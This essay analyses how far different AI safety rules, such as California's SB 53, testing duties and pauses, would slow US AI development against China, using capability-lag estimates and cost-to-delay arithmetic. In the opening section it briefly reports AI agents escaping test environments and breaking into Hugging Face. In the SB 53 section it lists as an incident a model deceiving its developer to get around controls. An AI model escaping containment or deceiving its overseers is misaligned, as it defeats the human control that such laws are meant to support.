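# Which AI safety measures slow a country's AI progress, and by how much

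## The dispute and the state of the US lead

Government rules on AI safety range from requiring companies to publish their safety policies to ordering them to stop training new models. In the United States, opponents of such rules often argue that any restraint would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule would delay American companies and how far ahead of Chinese companies they already are.

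The dispute came to a head in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, add Demis Hassabis of Google to the list. The idea already had support among staff: in July, by the count of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked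 the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. (The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not.)

The next day, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged that some regulation was necessary, without saying which, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

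The China argument is that AI will bring decisive economic and military advantages, and that the US lead is small enough to lose. An American rule binds only American developers, so any delay it causes helps their Chinese rivals catch up. If China then took the lead, the dangerous technology would exist anyway, controlled by a government that the United States trusts less.

### How a frontier model comes about

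Developers build a new model in stages. Researchers first run experiments, training many smaller models to find out which changes to the design, the data or the training procedure are worth keeping. In the training run that follows, thousands of chips spend weeks or months training one large model to predict text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, human judgements and tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and works through long problems. Staff then use the model inside the company, often for their own research, while others test it. Finally, the developer releases the model. Some developers sell access and keep the model on their own machines, while others publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone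 with enough hardware can run it. Models with published weights are called open-weight, and they include most of the leading Chinese models.

These stages overlap. A company runs experiments for its next model while it tests the current one, and it may use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

AI models improve through more computing power, which allows larger training runs and more experiments, and through better methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The first models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning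 have gained 6 points a year.

Better methods can also make up for having much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it marks as speculative, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth as many. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 to GPT-5's 150, and came out three months later. Some of the methods may be borrowed. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close through loopholes in US export controls on chips and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that account.

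The third driver is AI itself, which does a growing share of the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues judge that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support. If they are right, computing power becomes more valuable, because a developer can use it to run additional AI systems that do research as well as to run experiments. AI systems that speed up the development of their successors create a loop called recursive self-improvement.

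### The lead in computing power

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at about 9 to 1. He calls this a multiyear lead and contrasts it with a research lead of a few months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Both figures can be right if China held about 8 percent of the total and other countries held the rest. They measure somewhat different things, though, because a count by location assigns chips rented by foreign firms to the host country. Carnegie also regards the lead as fragile, because electricity supply and permitting limit how fast American companies can build.

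The ratio of computing power between countries overstates any one company's advantage over its rival, because several American developers divide the US total and much of it serves customers. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the ratio because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The two estimates roughly fit a square-root rule, under which a developer needs four times the computing power to work twice as fast. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips while the American companies went on competing, a single US developer's advantage would fall below 3.5 to 1. Parrack considers this case as an objection to his own argument.

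### The lead in months

The lead in capability is smaller and harder to measure. The most careful public estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of four months. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

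CAISI borrows its method from the design of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with a probability that depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date, and the lag is the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model with the same ability.

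On Epoch AI's index, which works on a similar principle, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The range is wide partly because models are released at intervals. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, between the best American scores of that March and April, so it was three to four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower, at 144.6, but came out in December, eight months after the American model with that score. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 spans about six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

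The estimated lag also depends on how it is defined. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that two models seldom have exactly the same score. Comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it makes the lag look short, while comparing it with the next one below makes the lag look long. The author prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

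More recent figures suggest a shorter lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though this compares China with the United States only indirectly. The same page gives an average gap of 8 points, which would equal almost seven months at the older rate of 14 points a year. Either the frontier moved faster in early 2026 than before, or the intervals between releases distort the measured lag. If the frontier did speed up, the lag in months could shrink while the capability gap stayed the same, and each month of delay would mean a greater loss of capability than before.

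The low estimates of the lead date mostly from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had overtaken Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of the comparison site Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, while Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 problems in which the model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the target, while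 the strongest US models achieved it in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These tests cover only hacking and don't give an overall lag in months, but they make it hard to accept that the gap is a couple of weeks across the whole frontier.

Some reports give the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a record low of 6 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 is about one percentage point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three school-level mathematics contests, but both models score above 95 percent, which leaves little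 room for a larger gap. On a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it, GLM-5.2 scores 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scores 78 percent. A small percentage gap is therefore compatible with a lag of six months or more.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and American developers may hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. In a spring 2026 forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant used release dates to put the gap at under two months. Another put the true gap at about six months, replying that Anthropic had been using a stronger model, Mythos, internally since February, while the Chinese model had probably come out within weeks of completion. The six-month figure is an outsider's guess, but release dates do seem to understate the gap. This matters most if the models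 that speed up research are the unreleased ones.

For released models, the best-supported estimate of the US lead seems to be roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. The lead may have grown since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Today's lag also doesn't predict what would happen if American companies slowed down. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) observe in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, it reflects both what Chinese developers can do by themselves and what they take from American models and chips.

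### Five kinds of measure

"Regulation" was a loose word in the September exchange. Amodei wanted slower development. His company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked on the same day for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones, as Berkowitz reports. The question to Trump joined slowing down and regulation in one sentence, and he gave one answer to both. The blogger Scott Alexander had already asked for more precision in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the most discussed safety bills of the preceding year. Five different kinds of measure go by the name:

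- Transparency and incident-reporting laws oblige developers to publish their safety policies and test results, and to tell the authorities about serious safety failures within a set time, but give nobody the power to block a model.
- Testing before release means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public gets it, in some versions with a government that can refuse approval.
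- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models cause.
- Limits on computing power set a ceiling on what may go into one training run or into a developer's research.
- Pauses halt training, research or release for a time; a milder relative, pacing, keeps frontier research running below its maximum speed.

These measures act on different stages of development. A reporting duty adds paperwork alongside the research. A test before release delays the last stage, when the developer may already be using the model internally. A cap on computing power for research limits the experiments developers can run.

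## How to measure what a rule costs in speed

A rule's effect on speed is how much later a country's developers reach a given capability because of it. A rule can cause delay in four ways. It can divert money or computing power from research. It can add days to the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date (work done in parallel with this chain causes no delay). It can make researchers wait for sign-offs, sit in meetings with lawyers or leave for an employer with fewer rules. And it can make AI a less attractive investment, so developers raise less money for chips and staff.

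A rule's price in dollars is a poor guide to how long it delays AI development. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but staff also have to set up access to the model, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. However cheap the test is, it delays a developer for that whole period if the developer may not use the model until the results arrive, but causes no delay if the developer carries on with its research in the meantime.

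### Which delays count

Some delays happen once and others build up. A rule that makes developers wait 30 days once leaves them 30 days behind where they would have been, both after one year and after five. A rule that slows research by 2 percent leaves them about a week behind after one year and more than five weeks behind after five. If a rule requires a 30-day wait for every new model, the delays don't add up as long as developers build the next model during the wait. But if they need each model to build its successor, three models a year would mean 90 lost days a year.

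The effect of a delay also depends on whether the rule holds up a model's release or its use inside the company. If only the release is delayed, customers have to wait and the developer earns no revenue from the model in the meantime, but its researchers can keep working with it, so the next model may still arrive on time. A comparison of release dates would still show the United States falling behind by the full length of the delay, even though American developers had lost little or no capability.

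A rule that delays one company can delay the country by less. If the leading American developer has to stop for 60 days and its closest American rival is 20 days behind, the country reaches the next capability 20 days late, because the rival gets there first. The country also keeps any staff and money that move from one American developer to another. A law that binds every American developer removes most of this protection, so a national rule can delay the country more than any one company's experience would suggest.

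### Alexander's estimate

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated what transparency laws such as California's SB 53 would cost. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test publicly available models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the testing, since it would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

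Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1 percent of training costs. He had heard that safety advocates would next ask for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, and he added perhaps another 1 percent for these. If American developers could previously train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent rise in cost would reduce the ratio to about 9.8.

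The testing budget is the most reliable number here, but it hardly affects the result. Nine-tenths of the first 1 percent comes from suggestions by unnamed employees, and the second 1 percent is a guess about laws that nobody had written yet. The cost of training GPT-6 was also a forecast. If the true figure were $2.5 billion, testing alone would come to 1 percent, before counting any delay. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, so 10 percent seems a reasonable high estimate.

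A bigger problem is that his 1 percent figure mixes money with time. More funding can offset higher testing costs, but not a two-week wait for permission.

### From a share of cost to days

For the part of the burden that really is money, Alexander's figures allow a conversion into time. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Call this period T, and assume that every further tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time. An advantage by a factor R is then worth T × log₁₀(R). If a rule raises the cost of training by a share c, a developer with a fixed budget can afford only 1/(1 + c) as much computing power. It falls behind by:

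delay = T × log₁₀(1 + c)

| Rise in cost | Delay if tenfold compute is worth one year | Delay if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 64 days | 129 days |
| 100% | 110 days | 220 days |

Alexander's 2 percent increase in training costs therefore means a delay of three to six days, and the high case of 10 percent means 15 to 30 days. To erase a four-month lead, the low end of the range for mid-2026, a rule would have to raise training costs by about 47 percent if ten times as much computing power is worth two years of progress, or by about 115 percent if it is worth one.

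The conversion assumes that the developer's budget is fixed, although a company might raise more money or cut something other than research. It also assumes that computing power alone determines how good a model is, and it leaves out waiting and friction.

The one-to-two-year figure is rough, but it can be checked against the existing American lead. For Parrack's 3.5-to-1 ratio of computing power between leading American and Chinese developers, the formula gives a lead of 6.5 to 13 months, while the measured lead was roughly four to eight months. Either the formula overstates the effect of computing power, in which case the delays in the table are too long, or Chinese developers make up some of the difference by copying.

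The formula may underestimate the delays because it gives a one-off loss. A developer that pays 2 percent more stays three to six days behind for as long as the rule lasts. But developers also use computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, and having less of it slows that work. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates, a 2 percent rise in the cost of research computing slows research by about 1 percent, a loss of three to four days every year. A 10 percent rise would mean losing about 17 days a year. These losses are small compared with a lead of several months, but they accumulate.

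### Friction inside the company

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his arithmetic. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that the 1 to 2 percent figure holds only if a company can keep safety compliance strictly separate from everything else, which he thinks no organisation can do. People who have to coordinate with more colleagues try out fewer ideas in a week. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. Krishnan thinks the department strains the business by far more than 2.5 percent, though he adds that Facebook presumably considers it worth it. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies hope to hire want more compliance work.

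Krishnan doesn't measure the strain. A legal department also handles contracts, lawsuits and acquisitions, so its size is a poor measure of how much strain a single law adds. On talent, one reader commented on the essay that the strong researchers he knew wanted to build advanced AI with some care, and that many of them had ended up at Anthropic. Both men offer only impressions, and the effect could go in either direction.

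Alexander's contacts, like Krishnan, said that direct spending was the smaller part of the burden, which is why Alexander multiplied it by ten. The two writers disagree about whether ten is enough. Apart from his further claim that rules ratchet upwards, Krishnan's objection is best expressed as a lower rate of progress. If a law slowed all of a company's research by 1 percent, the company would lose less than four days of progress a year. At 10 percent, it would lose more than five weeks a year, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

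A 10 percent slowdown seems implausible if a small compliance team can handle the law without involving researchers, but much more plausible if researchers need approval before each large experiment. The slowdown therefore depends on how many decisions a rule affects, and counting a company's lawyers doesn't measure that.

### Evidence from other industries

Many obligations in French labour law begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) compared firms on either side of this threshold to measure the law's effect, and found that the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below it.

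Firms of different sizes differ in many ways, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The economists therefore looked at how firms responded when demand in their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Growing demand normally leads to more innovation, since a new product has more potential buyers. Firms with just under 50 employees increased their innovation much less than others. They seem to have held back because growth would have brought them under the rules.

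From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth by about the same proportion, from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They estimated a welfare loss equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption, roughly twice what earlier studies found when they left out innovation.

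This gives Krishnan some support. The lost innovation is a little over twice the implied tax in percentage terms, and it comes from rules that have nothing to do with research. But the study doesn't show a burden many times larger than direct spending. The economists infer the 2.6 percent tax from how firms behave, so it already includes hidden costs as well as direct spending.

Only part of the French result carries over to frontier AI. A company that spends billions on a model can't escape a safety law by staying small, so the hesitation of firms just below the threshold has no real equivalent. However, most of the loss in the French model comes from larger firms, which innovate less because the rules cost them a share of what they gain by growing. This could happen to AI developers if the cost of a rule rose with their size, but a set of tests that costs $25 million whatever the company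 earns doesn't reduce the return on further research.

The French rules reduced only incremental innovation. Patents that later inventors often cited, or whose text was unusually novel, didn't decline. Aghion and colleagues explain that a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway will aim for a large success, to avoid ending up only slightly above it. This is only slightly reassuring for AI, because much frontier progress probably comes from many small improvements. If a safety law slowed frontier research by 5.7 percent, the loss would be about three weeks a year.

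The effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, look much worse. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law, which took effect in May 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Using a market model, they estimated that it reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* puts the fall in new apps at 47 percent and the fall in successful new apps at more than 40 percent, so the law seems to have kept out good apps as well as bad ones.

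The first of these figures probably overestimates the law's effect on app departures. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. Other changes in the Play Store at around the same time may explain many of the departures. The lack of a comparison group also weakens the figures for new apps, though the response concentrates on the apps that disappeared.

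Even if the figures were right, they would be weak evidence about the largest AI developers. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a modest fixed cost is enough to make their owners give up. No company would abandon a model that cost billions to train just to avoid $25 million of testing. The GDPR result is more relevant to start-ups that might reach the frontier, and a good argument for exempting them until they do.

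Neither case measures how much a rule slows researchers inside a very large, well-funded company. For that, we have only what Alexander's contacts suggested and Krishnan's belief that the true figure is higher.

### Why a month now costs more

AI developers make more progress in a month than they used to, so a rule that delays them by a month now sets them back further. METR measures this progress by giving a model tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long skilled humans need for each. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled humans two hours, though the model usually finishes them much faster.

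If the horizon doubles every D days, it would be 2^(d/D) times as long without a delay of d days. Earlier this year METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record, which begins in 2019, and about 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Without a 30-day delay, the horizon would be 11 percent longer if the doubling time is 196 days, 17 percent longer if it is 131 days, and 21 percent longer if it is 110 days.

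The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. An error of 10 percent would put the value of 30 days between 19 and 23 percent. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

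Whether the trend describes ordinary research is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The 21 percent figure is therefore probably too high for research that a computer can't score.

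METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

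The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

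If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, and training compute hasn't accelerated, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't accelerated either, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

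Converting a rule's cost into days of delay through computing power alone leaves out the effect of losing AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that additional AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power holding it back, though he thinks a shortage could still slow it later. A rule that stopped a developer from using its newest model internally would barely affect its budget but would take away some of this labour.

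The delay can be shorter than the ban. Suppose a developer had to use its previous model for a month, and its progress slowed from twice the old pace to one and a half times. It would lose a quarter of the month's progress, or about a week. It would lose the whole month only if work on the next model couldn't continue without the banned one.

Faster progress also widens the difference between the delay caused by rules that cost money and the delay caused by rules that make developers wait. If progress were twice as fast, developers would make up for a given shortage of computing power in half the time. The three-to-six-day delay from a 2 percent cost would shrink to between one and a half and three days, but a 30-day wait would still take 30 days. If both countries sped up equally and the gap in capability stayed the same, a six-month lead would become a three-month lead, and the wait would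 use up a third of it instead of a sixth.

### Rules for developers and rules for users

These estimates all concern rules for the companies that build frontier models. Other laws regulate the businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI, and their costs arise at those institutions. Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which would have required institutions that use AI in important decisions to assess every year whether their systems discriminated unlawfully. They would also have had to tell the people affected and give them a way to appeal.

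A testing duty adds little to a frontier developer's enormous budget. The Colorado duties would have applied to thousands of organisations, many of them small, and Astral Codex Ten argues that some would have avoided AI altogether rather than deal with the paperwork. The evidence from France and the GDPR is more relevant to laws like Colorado's than to frontier testing duties, because it also concerns many smaller firms weighing a fixed burden against a modest gain.

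The effect of Colorado's 2024 law can't be measured because the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan committee. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the annual assessments and the general duty of care but keeps requirements to disclose AI use and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and starts on 1 January 2027 unless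 a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

A law of this kind slows frontier development only indirectly, by reducing what developers earn from their customers. If it cut their income by 2 percent and they cut spending on computing power by the full amount of the loss, they would again fall three to six days behind, on Alexander's exchange rate. The larger effect would be slower adoption of AI across the economy. Alexander thinks China hopes to win on adoption, by using slightly weaker models in factories, schools and drones sooner than the United States does.

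## Transparency and incident-reporting laws

The American transparency laws for frontier developers also require incident reports. Neither the transparency requirements nor the reporting requirements let officials stop a model, so any delay must come from the work of complying or from what other people do with the information.

California passed the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 collects evidence first because legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. Some groups that usually oppose regulation have accepted this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point",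 and the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the choice to require disclosure rather than approval before release.

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

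Few companies qualify. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, expected five to eight. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used Epoch AI's estimates and counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's speculative estimate puts even GPT-5 slightly below the threshold. Outsiders have to guess at training compute, so the true count may well be higher.

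The law doesn't exempt foreign developers, but training Kimi K2 Thinking took only about a twenty-fourth of the threshold amount of compute. In practice the duties seem to fall mainly on American companies, which is a premise of the China argument.

### The work each duty creates

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Lawyers and policy staff can do this work while research continues, so it causes no delay.

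SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which could slow its AI development. For example, a company might have promised to run tests that take one to two weeks, like METR's standard evaluation, before it uses a new model extensively for its own work. Before the law, a company in a hurry could skip the tests, but now it would risk a fine. If researchers needed each model to build the next and the company finished three models a year, running the tests would delay its progress by three to six weeks a year.

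That case is pessimistic, because the company chose what to promise and can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Enforcement is also patchy. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

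A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a model. The basic report covers details such as supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models, meets this requirement if it contains the same information. A late report could delay a release by some days, but the law doesn't count internal use as deployment, so research with the model could continue in the meantime.

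Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this causes death or injury;
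- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report only has to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Investigating the incident takes much longer than writing the report, but a company would presumably want to investigate anyway. A reporting deadline could still slow research if the engineers who investigate also keep the research systems running.

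SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect companies to revise employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and training. Personnel departments can make these changes without involving most researchers.

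### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The table draws on CSIS and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties from 10²³, fuller duties from 10²⁵ |
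| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Outside evaluators | Optional, but developers must disclose their role | Optional, but developers must disclose their role | Required by a voluntary code, with exceptions |
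| Whistleblower protection | In the law | None in the law | Under a separate directive |

New York's RAISE Act adds a registration duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the programme's costs. The duty is weaker than a licence because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details rather than the model, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against violations, which is slightly closer to a power to stop a model.

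The EU's AI Act requires more than transparency. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. American developers that sell in Europe therefore already do much of what California's SB 53 requires, so the law adds less work for them than it would if all its duties were new. The EU deadlines in the table come from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

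### Estimates in hours and dollars

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) doesn't estimate what SB 53 costs developers. It lists costs to the state, chiefly about $2 million a year for eight posts at the state's Department of Justice, and reprints both sides' claims about the effect on developers. The bill's sponsors called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Chamber of Progress, a trade association, complained that companies would have to plan for every conceivable misuse. In part of its letter, it criticizes a $100 million spending threshold that isn't in the final law, so at least some of its objections concern an earlier draft.

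The nearest official figure comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it quarterly. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Trade groups thought the estimate was far too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year.

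Rinehart, also of the American Enterprise Institute, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. For a California privacy rule that makes businesses assess the risks of processing personal data, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120. ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For the Commerce Department rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280.

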